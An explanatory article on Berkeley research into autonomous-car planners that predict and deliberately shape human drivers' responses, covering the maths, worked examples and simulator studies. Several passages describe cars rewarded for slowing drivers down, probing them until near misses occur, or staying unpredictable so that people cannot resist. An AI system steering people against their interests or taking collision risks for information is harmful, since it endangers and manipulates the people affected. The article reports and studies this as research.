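# Autonomous cars that plan to influence human drivers: the backing-up example of Sadigh and colleagues

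## How a car can plan for a driver's response

An autonomous car's motion planner is the software that chooses, moment by moment, how the car steers and accelerates. In 2016 Dorsa Sadigh, Shankar Sastry, Sanjit Seshia and Anca Dragan, all then at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Their planner predicts how a nearby human driver will respond to each action the car might take, and it chooses the car's actions partly to bring about a particular response. In a driving simulator, it found an unusual manoeuvre for intersections in which the car backs up slightly and the human driver goes first, although nobody had programmed reversing as a signal.

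Such a car influences the driver. A system influences a person, in the sense used here, when it changes what they do through an action it chose at least partly because it predicted that change. For example, a car that brakes in order to slow the driver behind it influences that driver. If the car brakes for a cat and this makes the driver behind brake too, it affects the driver but doesn't influence them in this sense.

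### Cars that stayed out of the way

In the mid-2010s, most autonomous cars first forecast where each nearby car would go, then looked for a path that kept clear of the forecast positions. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral thesis that describes the Berkeley method in full, lists the usual forecasting models: the other driver keeps the same velocity, follows one of a few known trajectories, or deviates unpredictably within fixed bounds. None of these forecasts changes in response to what the autonomous car does, so the car treats the other driver as a moving obstacle to avoid.

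This approach is fairly safe but makes the car drive timidly. Suppose the car needs to merge into a dense lane. If it predicts that every vehicle in that lane will hold its speed, it never finds a big enough gap, so it waits. A real driver would probably slow down once the car began to move over, but the car's prediction doesn't account for that. Roboticists call this the "frozen robot" problem. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) add that treating drivers as obstacles whose motion the car can't change can sometimes be unsafe as well as slow.

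Four-way stops, where every approach has a stop sign and drivers work out the order among themselves, are hard for the same reason. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, has reported a car that stopped indefinitely at an intersection because human drivers on the other road never fully stopped. The software treated each rolling car as taking the right of way.

Google's engineers had already written a rule for this. At a robotics conference in 2011, they showed a car that yielded at a four-way intersection according to the road rules, then advanced a little to show its intention if the other drivers did not reciprocate. Chris Urmson, the project's technical lead, said the car could not drive in the real world without such programming, according to PhysOrg's *IROS gets earful on Google's self-driving cars* (2011). Yet in September 2015 Fortune quoted Urmson calling the prototypes "a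 little more cautious than they need to be". It reported that human drivers had hit the cars from behind in 12 of their 16 minor accidents, possibly because of that caution. Google was by then designing the cars to creep at stop signs and pause less often, as people do.

A hand-written rule that makes the car creep helps in the situation its programmer had in mind. Sadigh and three co-authors wanted the planner to produce such behaviour itself, so it had to represent how the car's own actions change what the human does next, which the two-stage design leaves out.

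The two-stage design has remained common. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh (2020) wrote that the industry still commonly treated human drivers as moving obstacles. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) says that most planners that try to account for other agents' behaviour predict it first and then plan, which makes them over-cautious.

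### From a two-player game to a leader and a follower

Some notation is needed. Let $x$ be the state of the road: in the simulator, the position, heading and speed of each car. The autonomous car chooses controls $u_R$ (R for robot) and the human chooses controls $u_H$, each a sequence of steering and acceleration inputs over the next $N$ time steps. The state at each step follows from the previous state and both sets of controls:

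$$x^{t+1} = f(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

The method models the car and the human as agents that each choose the actions that score highest under a reward function, which is a formula that scores outcomes. The car's reward function $R_R$ adds up its score over the $N$ steps, and $R_H$ does the same for the human. Each function depends on the controls of both the car and the human, since a collision is bad for both, whoever steered into it.

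The car and the driver are playing a game in the mathematical sense, because the best action for each depends on what the other does. The game has incomplete information, since the driver does not know what the engineers programmed the car to optimise and the car cannot directly observe what the driver wants. The textbook solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own.

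Sadigh's thesis gives two reasons for not solving that game. First, solving it takes a prohibitive amount of computation even when the players have a short list of discrete moves, and Sadigh knew of no method for continuous ones, which driving requires. Second, people "do not solve games in everyday tasks when they are not playing chess". A further problem is that a game can have several equilibria. At a four-way stop, "I go, you wait" and "you go, I wait" can both be equilibria, and the mathematics does not determine which one the other driver has in mind.

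This justification came after the planner. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the work, lists the game formulation and its limitations among its additions to the 2016 papers. The second reason is also open to dispute, even within the group. Fisac and colleagues, who include Sadigh, Sastry and Dragan, call it "both useful and reasonable" to model drivers as thinking through the next few seconds of an interaction, and made a longer game computable by simplifying the physics of the cars.

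The 2016 planner replaces the full game with a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action first and a follower then makes a best response to it. A best response is the action that scores highest for one agent when the other agent's action is taken as fixed. Here the car leads. The human, in the thesis's account, extrapolates from what the car has done so far to what it will do over the next few steps, and picks the best reply. The planner then goes one step further and sets the human's extrapolation equal to the car's actual plan, on the ground that the horizon is short enough for a driver to see what is coming. That gives

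$$u_H^*(x, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

for the human, where "arg max" means the choice of $u_H$ that makes the expression largest, and

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big)$$

for the car. The second formula contains the first, so to score any candidate plan the software has to work out what the human would do about it. A moving-obstacle planner solves almost the same problem. It has a fixed forecast where this one has $u_H^*(x, u_R)$, and so nothing the car does can change the human's part of the score.

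The two cars together form what control engineers call an underactuated system, in which the controller directly moves only some of the parts. The standard example is a cart with a pole hinged on top, in which a motor drives the cart and the pole moves only because the cart does. Similarly, the autonomous car controls itself and affects the human's car only through the driver's reactions. The pole follows simple physics, but predicting each of the driver's reactions requires solving an optimisation problem to find the driver's best action.

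The simplification assumes that the driver foresees the car's plan and accommodates it without trying to change it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) state in a companion paper, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, that they model the human as having access to the plan in advance. Fisac and colleagues object to both assumptions. They write that foreseeing the plan is "hardly realistic" except over very short horizons, and that a driver who only follows reverses the earlier mistake of having the car do all the adjusting. A planner that expects people to give way can become aggressive. Sadigh concedes in the thesis that the model would not work well in adversarial situations, but defends it as good enough for everyday ones.

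The formulation is still in use. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, presents the same pair of nested problems and notes that nesting them is computationally demanding. The concern about aggression also remains. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) find a leader-follower bias even in newer planners that predict other drivers with learned models and solve no explicit game, because in those planners, too, the car acts and everyone else reacts.

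### Learning what a driver cares about

None of this works without $R_H$, and drivers do not come with their reward functions written down. The Berkeley group used inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out a person's reward function from examples of what the person does. They assumed that a driver's reward at each moment is a weighted sum of features, $r_H = w \cdot \phi$. They chose the features $\phi$ by hand and left the weights $w$ for the data to settle. The thesis describes five:

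- distance to the edges of the road
- distance to the middle of the lane
- the squared gap between the car's speed and the speed limit
- how well the car's heading lines up with the road
- closeness to the other car, scored by a bell-shaped bump around it that stretches along its direction of travel

To find the weights, the method treats the driver as a noisy optimiser. Better trajectories are exponentially more likely than worse ones, but no trajectory is impossible:

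$$P(u_H \mid x, w) = \frac{\exp R_H(x, u_R, u_H)}{\int \exp R_H(x, u_R, \tilde{u}_H)\, d\tilde{u}_H}$$

The denominator adds up the same quantity over everything the driver could have done, which turns the scores into probabilities. The group then looked for the $w$ that makes the recorded driving most probable. If the recorded driver stays near the lane centre even when cutting a corner would save time, the lane weight will be large relative to the speed weight. To find $w$, the group used an existing algorithm that suits continuous controls and works even if each demonstration is only better than small variations on it.

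The recorded driving came from one person, who drove in the simulator among several autonomous cars. Those cars followed precomputed routes, so they never reacted to anything. The planner then used a single set of weights for every driver it met. Sadigh says in the thesis that the method relies heavily on this approximation, and the companion paper begins to relax it by letting the car estimate what kind of driver it faces.

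The first four features depend only on the human's own car, and the fifth depends on where the autonomous car is. The planner can therefore foresee influencing the driver only through the driver's interest in not hitting the autonomous car. The model has no term for courtesy or for reading a reversing car as an invitation. When the autonomous car backs away from an intersection, the predicted penalty for entering falls, the speed term outweighs it, and the modelled driver goes. A real driver may go because they take the same movement as a polite gesture, in which case the prediction is still right but the model doesn't include the driver's reason.

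The learning stage models the driver as a probability distribution over possible responses, but the planner uses only the most probable one, as though the driver were certain to make it. Sadigh lists planning with the whole distribution among the next steps for the research.

### Planning a few steps at a time

The car uses model predictive control, planning a few steps ahead, carrying out the first step, then planning again from the new situation. A short planning horizon keeps the computation manageable and suits sensors with limited range. It also makes the assumption that the human can foresee the plan more plausible, since a car's position is much easier to predict one second ahead than ten. Replanning limits the damage from a wrong prediction, because if the driver does something unexpected, the next plan starts from what the driver did. The drawback is that the car cannot take into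 account benefits that arrive only beyond the horizon.

Within each planning cycle the software starts from a candidate plan $u_R$ and improves it by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the plan raise the car's reward fastest. The plan affects that reward by two routes, directly and by way of the human's reply:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}$$

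The two slopes of $R_R$ on the right-hand side are easy to get, because the programmers have a formula for $R_R$ and can differentiate it. The rate at which the human's best response changes as the car's plan changes, $\partial u_H^*/\partial u_R$, is harder to get, because $u_H^*$ is the output of an optimisation and has no formula. One could estimate this rate by changing the plan slightly in every direction and solving the human's problem again each time, but that would be slow.

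The group's way round this is implicit differentiation, which exploits a property of any smooth maximum. At the top of a hill the ground is level, so at the human's best response the slope of $R_H$ with respect to $u_H$ is zero:

$$\frac{\partial R_H}{\partial u_H}\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big) = 0$$

This holds for every plan the car might choose, so the left-hand side must stay at zero as $u_R$ varies. Differentiating with respect to $u_R$ gives

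$$\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R} = 0$$

and rearranging gives the missing piece:

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

The factor on the right measures how much a change in the car's plan tilts the human's hill. The factor in brackets measures how sharply the hill is curved. A driver with a sharply peaked preference barely moves when the hill tilts, and one who is nearly indifferent between several speeds moves a lot. Both factors are matrices, because each plan is a list of many numbers, and their order matters. (The companion paper prints them the other way round; the thesis has them as here.)

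With this expression, the software solves the driver's optimisation problem once for each candidate plan and uses the solution to compute the gradient. It passes the gradient to a standard optimiser, L-BFGS, and the whole process runs in close to real time. The method requires $R_H$ to be smooth, with no hard limits on the driver's choices at the optimum. Because the search is local, it finds a plan that no small change would improve, which may not be the best plan available.

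### A worked example

An invented example, far simpler than the real planner, shows the machinery at work. A car and a human driver face each other's paths at an intersection. The car moves a distance $r$, where a negative number means backwards, and the human advances a distance $h$. Let the human's reward function be

$$R_H = h(1 - r) - \frac{h^2}{2}$$

so that going forward is worth more the further back the car stands, and each extra bit of advance is worth less than the last. The slope with respect to $h$ is $1 - r - h$, which is zero at $h^* = 1 - r$. If the car stays put, the human advances 1. The implicit formula agrees: both second derivatives equal $-1$, so $\partial h^*/\partial r = -1$, and each unit the car retreats brings the human forward by one.

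Suppose the car's reward function is $h - r^2$, which rewards the human's advance and penalises the car for moving in either direction. A planner that treats $h$ as fixed can only minimise the penalty, so it leaves the car at $r = 0$. A planner that substitutes the human's best response maximises $(1 - r) - r^2$ instead. At $r = 0$ the gradient of this objective is $-1$, which comes entirely from the effect of $r$ on the human's response. Following the gradient moves the car back to $r = -1/2$, and the human then advances 1.5. The car incurs a penalty of 0.25 in exchange for an extra 0.5 of human progress, although its reward function has no term that rewards reversing.

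Flipping one sign changes the car's reward function to $-h - r^2$, so the car gets more reward when the human holds back. The same planner now maximises $-(1 - r) - r^2$ by moving the car forward to $r = 1/2$, which limits the human's advance to 0.5.

| Car's reward function | Treatment of the human | Car moves ($r$) | Human advances ($h$) | Human's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h - r^2$ | fixed forecast | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
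| $h - r^2$ | best response | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| $-h - r^2$ | best response | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The driver scores more than twice as high on their own reward function when the car backs up as when it stays put, and only a quarter as high when it pushes forward. The last two rows use the same model of the driver and the same optimisation method, so whether the planner helps or hinders the driver depends on the sign that the designer put in front of $h$.

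## The car that backs up and the car that probes

### Backing up at a four-way stop

The backing-up manoeuvre comes from a simulated four-way stop, with the autonomous car and a human driver on crossing roads. With its ordinary reward function, the autonomous car went first. After the researchers added one term to that function, the car rolled back slightly and the human went first.

The ordinary function, as Sadigh describes it in the thesis, resembles the human driver's own: it rewards speed and penalises getting close to other vehicles. For each test the group added a term for something they wanted the human to do, which at the intersection meant crossing first:

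$$R_R = R_{\text{control}} + R_{\text{affect}}$$

The researchers put the goal of affecting the driver into the car's reward function, so only the method of achieving it emerged from the planner's optimisation.

Reversing scored well because it lowers the driver model's penalty for coming close to the autonomous car. When the car waits at the stop line, the bump-shaped penalty around it extends across the human's path through the intersection. As an invented example, suppose this path runs 3 metres in front of the car and the bump has a standard deviation of 3 metres in that direction. A human crossing there incurs about 61% of the maximum penalty. If the car backs up one metre, the figure drops to about 41%. That can be enough to make a modelled driver cross if they were already close to doing so.

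Anca Dragan, the senior roboticist on the project, gave much the same explanation in 2016 in Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around*. A car that is backing up is clearly not about to pull out, so the danger of hitting it is very low, "compared even with the robot just sitting there". She added that the driver model came from highway driving, where people speed up when they have more space around them. The planner applied the same preference to an intersection.

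Learning a reward function makes this transfer possible, because the function scores any arrangement of cars, including ones the recorded driver never met. A table of reactions observed on the highway would have had no entry for a car reversing at a stop sign. The function's scores for new arrangements can be wrong, and the only way to find out is to put people in those situations.

### Ten drivers in a simulator

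The group recruited ten licensed drivers, eight men and two women, who had all driven for at least two years. They used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a two-dimensional simulator that shows the road from above and treats each car as a point with a heading and a speed. The autonomous car used its ordinary reward function in the control condition and the function with the extra term in the experimental condition.

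Significantly more drivers crossed first in the experimental condition ($\chi^2(1, 129) = 106.41$, $p < 0.0001$). The $p$ value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the extra term had no effect. The statistic came from a regression that allowed for differences between individual drivers, and it leaves little doubt that these ten people behaved differently towards the two versions of the car.

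It is harder to tell how much of the difference came from the reversing. The control car drove through the intersection first, whereas the reversing car gave up its turn, and the experiment had no condition in which the car simply waited. Most drivers will eventually go if the other car doesn't, and that alone may explain some of the effect. Dragan's remark about a car "just sitting there" describes the model's prediction, which the study did not test on people.

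There is some reason to think a clear cue would help. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026), drivers slowed down at an intersection where the right of way was ambiguous, even though neither car was technically obliged to stop. The researchers tentatively attributed this to hesitance about what the autonomous car would do. A car that visibly backs up might remove that hesitance.

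Politeness may also influence drivers, although the driver model leaves it out. Research on it is recent. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds a yielding algorithm from data on human drivers at ambiguous intersections, and reports finding no earlier controlled study of how reciprocal behaviour by autonomous cars affects drivers.

The simulator limits the result in other ways. A small retreat is easy to see from above and probably harder to see through a windscreen from the side. Nobody in the study could get hurt. Sadigh lists the simple simulator and the short planning horizon among the work's limitations, and considers the restriction to a single human driver an even bigger one. At a real four-way stop, another car may well be waiting just behind the car that is about to reverse. According to the Nextgov article, backing up would be the wrong choice where it created a collision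 risk, but a planner can only avoid that risk if its model includes the car behind.

### Slowing a driver down and moving one sideways

The same ten people also drove in two highway scenarios. In one, the autonomous car and the human's car started in separate lanes, and the researchers subtracted the human's squared speed from the autonomous car's reward, so it scored higher the slower the human drove. The autonomous car merged in front of the human, who braked. The human's squared speed was significantly lower than in the control condition ($F(1, 160) = 228.54$, $p < 0.0001$), where the human kept speeding up. An $F$ statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, and values far above 1 indicate a real difference.

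In the other scenario, the autonomous car started ahead of the human in the same lane, and the extra term rewarded a human position further to the left in one version and further to the right in another. The car placed itself across two lanes, leaving the third open, and the drivers moved into it. The effect was again significant ($F(2, 227) = 55.58$, $p < 0.0001$), and each version differed from the control in the intended direction.

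Sadigh and colleagues also plotted a simulated driver who follows the model exactly. In the braking scenario, the real drivers changed their speed in the predicted direction but did not match the simulated driver. The model was accurate enough for the car to choose an action that worked, but not to predict precisely what each person would do.

All of these results come from ten people. The second number in each bracket is large because each participant contributed many measurements, so the tests show that the effects were consistent for these drivers but not how common such reactions are among drivers in general. The encounters were also brief, and *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) later found that this kind of influence fades when people meet the car repeatedly.

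The researchers made the car slow the human driver and move them sideways only to test whether the planner could produce a chosen reaction, and they chose reactions that were easy to measure. The same planner that helps a driver at the four-way stop can also hinder one on the highway, as with the flipped sign in the worked example.

The group then removed the extra term and rewarded the car simply for reaching its destination quickly. Sadigh and colleagues report that it still merged in front of the human, because the planner predicted that the human would brake and make room. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows that a planner that treated the human as a moving obstacle merged behind. This case is stronger evidence than the four-way stop that influence can arise without being designed in, because the reward function had no term for what the human should do. Slowing the human down helped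 the car reach its destination quickly.

### Acting in order to find out

With a single driver model, the car can't detect when the person it is facing has picked up a phone. In the companion paper, Sadigh and colleagues had the car work out what kind of driver it was facing, and rewarded it for provoking reactions that would reveal this. People do something similar when they edge towards the next lane to see whether the driver there will let them in.

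Let $\theta$ be the driver's internal state, meaning something about the driver that the car can't observe directly. In the experiments it had two possible values, attentive and distracted. The car keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each value, and revises it after seeing what the human does:

$$b^{t+1}(\theta) \propto b^t(\theta)\, P(u_H \mid x^t, u_R, \theta)$$

The car uses Bayes' rule to multiply its old probability for each kind of driver by how likely that kind of driver was to react as this one did, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The likelihoods come from the noisy-optimiser model, with a separate reward function for each kind of driver. To model the distracted driver, the researchers manually lowered the weight on avoiding collisions in the learned reward function.

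Entropy measures how uncertain the belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta) \log b(\theta)$$

With two possibilities it is highest when both have probability 0.5, and zero when the car is certain. Information gain is the drop in entropy from one belief to the next. The planner adds it to the car's normal driving reward, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much a gain in certainty is worth:

$$r = r_R + \lambda\big(H(b^t) - H(b^{t+1})\big)$$

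In principle, a planner that could solve the whole problem, with the driver's state as a hidden variable, wouldn't need a bonus for learning. It would probe exactly when the expected benefit of the information outweighed the drawbacks of probing. That calculation takes too much computing, so most earlier methods watched the driver passively and acted on the current estimate. The bonus restores probing with much less computation, but it rewards the car for reducing its uncertainty even when the answer wouldn't change what the car does next. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by experiment and claimed only that their method estimates the driver's state better, not that it solves the larger problem better.

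An invented example shows why the bonus favours bold moves. A car at an intersection assigns equal probability to a human driver being attentive or distracted, so the entropy is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the car inches forward, an attentive driver slows down with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. The probability that the driver slows is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. If the driver slows, the probability that they are attentive rises to $0.45 / 0.55$, or about 0.82. If the driver keeps going, it falls to $0.05 / 0.45$, or about 0.11.

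The entropy is about 0.47 nats after the driver slows and about 0.35 after the driver keeps going. Weighted by how likely each reaction is, the average is 0.42, so the expected information gain is about 0.28 nats. If the car instead stays where it is, the two kinds of driver slow down with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, so either reaction barely changes the car's belief.

| Car's action | Attentive driver slows | Distracted driver slows | Belief in "attentive" if the driver slows | Belief in "attentive" if not | Expected gain (nats) |
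|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inches forward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Stays put | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.005 |

Inching forward yields about 55 times as much information as staying put. The actual planner works with continuous steering and acceleration instead of two reactions. For each kind of driver, it predicts a single best response to a candidate plan, calculates the probability the car would assign to each kind after observing that response, and averages the results over the kinds of driver. It therefore favours plans that attentive and distracted drivers would respond to very differently.

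Probing is influence in the sense used here. The car inches forward partly because the planner predicts that an attentive driver will slow down, and one who does has changed their driving in response to a test.

### Eight drivers, some of them playing a phone game

The researchers tested probing with eight people aged 21 to 26, in the same kind of simulator. Each participant drove both attentively and while playing a game on a mobile phone, and encountered both a probing car and a car that only watched. On the highway, the probing car nudged into the participant's lane or braked in front of them, and at an intersection it inched forward.

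On average, the car estimated the probability that a driver was attentive at 0.66 when people were paying attention and 0.34 when they were playing the phone game. The researchers used this comparison to check that the game had made a difference. The evidence for probing is a separate result, a significant interaction between the type of car and the state of the driver ($F = 1444.8$). Compared with the watching car, the probing car gave a higher probability of attentiveness for attentive drivers and a lower one for distracted drivers. In simulations before the study, passive watching sometimes led to drivers being misclassified.

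That $F$ value is probably so large partly because the analysis included time as a variable and so drew on many moments from each drive. Successive moments in one drive resemble each other, so they add much less evidence than new drivers would. The car also had only two categories for drivers. It could not represent an attentive driver who refuses to give way on principle, and might well have classed such a person as distracted.

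At the intersection, attentive drivers tended to slow down and let the probing car through. When the driver was distracted, the car stopped and even backed up to make room. The car in the earlier four-way stop experiment also reversed, but it did so to get the human to go, because its reward function included a term for that. The probing car had no such term. It reversed because the driver seemed likely to keep coming and its ordinary driving reward penalised a collision. Someone who saw only the two cars would have trouble telling these cases apart. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, which combines the two lines of work, mentions in one sentence both inching forward to see whether the car can go and reversing to make the other car go first, so the two are easy to conflate.

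Probing can also help the person being probed. In a simulation described in the thesis, the car was uncertain whether the driver beside it wanted to move into its lane. A passive car stayed alongside and could take a long time to find out. The probing car slowed down and shifted away from the driver, because someone who wanted to merge would then start moving over. The driver completed the merge sooner, even though the car's reward function did not reward helping. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) made such help the goal. In its simulation, a car first probes how much distance a driver likes to keep from the vehicle ahead, then changes lanes and opens a suitably sized gap for them before their lane ends. A car that gathered information passively had to open a wider gap, which disturbed the surrounding traffic more.

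### Near misses and untested acceptance

Probing is most dangerous with distracted drivers, the ones it is meant to detect. The car identifies them by their failure to react when it gets in their way, so each time it detects one, it has created a small hazard that it must then remove. In the study, the car returned to its own lane when a distracted driver failed to make room, and it braked less sharply in front of distracted drivers than in front of attentive ones.

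Sadigh reports in the thesis that the car's ordinary reward function, which balanced safety against reaching a goal, was not enough to keep the car safe in every experiment. In some cases the car came dangerously close to the human's vehicle or collided with it. In others it left the road or swerved back and forth within its lane. The penalty for a collision is finite, so the planner can accept some risk of one in return for enough progress or information. In a later summary, Sadigh writes that the user studies suggest cars of this kind can change lanes and coordinate at intersections "safely and efficiently". The thesis is less reassuring about safety, and tests with eighteen participants in a simulator could not establish whether such cars are safe.

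Sadigh and colleagues also did not ask people how they felt about being probed, though they acknowledge that drivers might not always react well to it. They also point out that their method treats the driver's internal state as fixed throughout an encounter, although the probe might change it. A defensive driver could become more aggressive if the car keeps testing them, and the car would then be measuring a reaction it had helped cause.

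## When drivers adapt or differ from the model

The 2016 planner predicts the same reaction to a manoeuvre no matter how many times a driver has already experienced it. But real drivers remember, so someone whom an autonomous car has cut off ten times may expect the eleventh attempt and accelerate to close the gap.

### Thirty-six encounters with the same car

In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) had people drive alongside a simulated car that solved the same kind of leader-follower game. Each person met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. Ten people drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, watching an animation of the start of each encounter and then choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass.

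The car's reward function penalised the human's progress. With $v_H$ for the human's speed and $c$ equal to 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, the car and the modelled driver scored

$$r_R = -v_H - 10c, \qquad r_H = v_H - 100c$$

at each moment, and the modelled driver also lost points for leaving the road. Relative to speed, the modelled driver minds a collision ten times as much as the car does, so the planner expects the human to be the one who gives way. Participants saw their own score on the screen, and it matched $r_H$. The model therefore had their incentives roughly right, but it had no way to represent what they learned.

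Online participants passed the car significantly more often in their last encounter than in their first ($Z = -5.798$, $p < 0.001$). The in-person drivers also got significantly further along the road by the end ($t(29) = -5.952$, $p < 0.001$). The online change at the roundabout alone was not significant ($p = 0.248$). Online participants rarely yielded there even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. But the in-person drivers changed more clearly at the roundabout than in the other two settings, so the online result is weak evidence that people don't adapt at roundabouts.

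The researchers had people practise until they reached expert-level scores, so that later improvement wouldn't simply come from getting better at the simulator. But they practised without the autonomous car, so some of the later improvement may reflect skill at driving around any other vehicle. A comparison car not designed to slow people down would have separated that skill from adaptation to the autonomous car.

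The participants earned points for progress and the car earned reward for preventing it, so participants gained by learning to get past the car. A driver has much less reason to resist a car that backs up for them. In the worked example with two cars at an intersection, the retreat raised the driver's score, and a driver who expects it can go sooner. The decline that Sagheb and colleagues measured may therefore not carry over to the four-way stop. However, the journal follow-up, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, points out that people may start to drive aggressively around a car that always yields. At the four-way stop, they would still go first, but might do so even when the car needed its turn.

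### Keeping drivers guessing

If people resist the car because they can predict it, one remedy is to make it harder to predict. Sagheb and colleagues proposed three ways to do this. The simplest adds random noise to the car's steering and acceleration, within limits meant to prevent a crash. Another rewards the car for taking a path unlike its earlier ones. The third rewards it for keeping people unsure of its objective:

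$$R_R = \sum_t r_R^t + \lambda H(b^{i+1})$$

Here $b^{i+1}$ is the driver's belief, at the start of the next encounter, about part of the car's reward function, such as whether the car avoids collisions, and $H$ is the entropy of that belief. This car's reward includes a bonus for making the driver more uncertain about the car. The 2016 probing car instead had a bonus for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver.

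The researchers tried the third version on a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while the drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each person met both an ordinary drone and an unpredictable one 25 times. The unpredictable drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way only at close range. Both drones reversed when a person insisted on going first, so the researchers used time spent reversing as a measure of failed influence. The ordinary drone spent significantly more time in reverse ($t(327) = 13.02$, $p < 0.001$).

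This supports the remedy better than the diagnosis. The ordinary drone did reverse more in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.09$). People may also have yielded to the unpredictable drone out of caution, since they could not tell whether it would avoid hitting them.

The 2025 follow-up goes further and models how people adapt. It gives the driver two hidden quantities: a current strategy $z$, such as defensive or aggressive driving, and a rule $\rho$ that determines how the strategy changes in response to the car. Both can change:

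$$z^{t+1} = g_s(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t, z^t, \rho^t), \qquad \rho^{t+1} = g_l(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t, \rho^t)$$

Earlier planners hold the rule fixed. In the new planner, the car keeps a probability distribution over both quantities, updates it as it observes the driver, and plans for how its actions will affect later encounters as well as the current one.

Twenty people then drove against the original planner, a version with added noise and the new planner, with 30 encounters on a highway and 30 at an intersection for each planner. All three planners slowed people down or held them back at first, but only the new one kept doing so. At the intersection, it also led to fewer collisions than the other two. Participants found the new planner harder to predict and reported changing their driving more because of it.

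The researchers still rewarded this car for slowing people down. The experiment therefore suggests that experience may not protect drivers from a car that works against their interests if the car's planner models how they learn.

Unpredictability is a poor choice when the car's goals are compatible with the driver's. Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, study a leader who does better when the follower can work out the leader's strategy from past encounters. Suppose a car stops for pedestrians half the time, at random. After four crossings, a pedestrian's estimate of that frequency has a standard error of 25 percentage points; after 100 crossings, it is 5. If the car always stops, one crossing is enough. Karabag and colleagues prove that the leader's loss from being hard to read shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ encounters, and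 that it disappears as the strategy becomes less random. In their simulated driving study with people, the less random strategies did better. Backing up at a four-way stop is one of these cases, because it works only if the other driver can tell that the car is giving way.

### Small errors in the driver model

A driver can also differ from the model the first time the car encounters them. The 2016 weights came from one person's driving, and the five features may leave out something that other people care about. In the thesis, Sadigh asks how large the difference has to be before a planned manoeuvre becomes unsafe, and uses falsification, a deliberate search for a counterexample, to find out.

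Let $R_H$ be the learned reward function, and suppose that the driver's true one never differs from it by more than $\delta$. The search holds the car's plan $u_R^*$ fixed and looks for the human actions that would be worst for the car, among all those that some driver within this margin might choose. There are infinitely many possible drivers to check, but Sadigh proves that the problem reduces to a much simpler one:

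$$\min_{u_H} R_R(x, u_R^*, u_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_H(x, u_R^*, u_H) > R_H^* - 2\delta$$

where $R_H^*$ is the learned score of the response that the planner expects. The margin is $2\delta$ because the true function could score one action $\delta$ higher than the learned function does and every other action $\delta$ lower. An action that looks almost $2\delta$ worse than the best one could then be the driver's real favourite.

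In the intersection example, when the car backs up by half a unit, the planner predicts that the human will advance 1.5 and score 1.125. Advancing some other distance $h$ lowers the score by $(h - 1.5)^2/2$, so the condition allows any $h$ within $2\sqrt{\delta}$ of 1.5. If $\delta$ is 0.01, less than 1% of the driver's score, the human might advance anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7. A reward function is nearly flat around its maximum, so a slight error in the scores can accompany a large error in the predicted action.

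Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, applied the search to two simulated manoeuvres. Neither ended in a collision when the human followed the learned model exactly. The search found a collision once $\delta$ reached 0.11 in a lane change and 0.025 at an intersection that the car planned to cross.

Those numbers mean little without an estimate of how wrong the model is. To get one, the researchers asked a person 100 times which of two trajectories they preferred. Suppose the person prefers trajectory A although the learned function scores B 0.05 higher. The errors in the two scores must then differ by more than 0.05. From the answers, they estimated how the errors were distributed and chose $\delta = 0.1$. With an error of that size, the intersection plan fails and the lane change narrowly passes.

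The estimate is uncertain, though. Sadigh and colleagues give 0.74 as its confidence level, but elsewhere define the same symbol as the tolerated error, which would make the confidence only 0.26. They also acknowledge that people's preferences when comparing trajectories may differ from how they drive.

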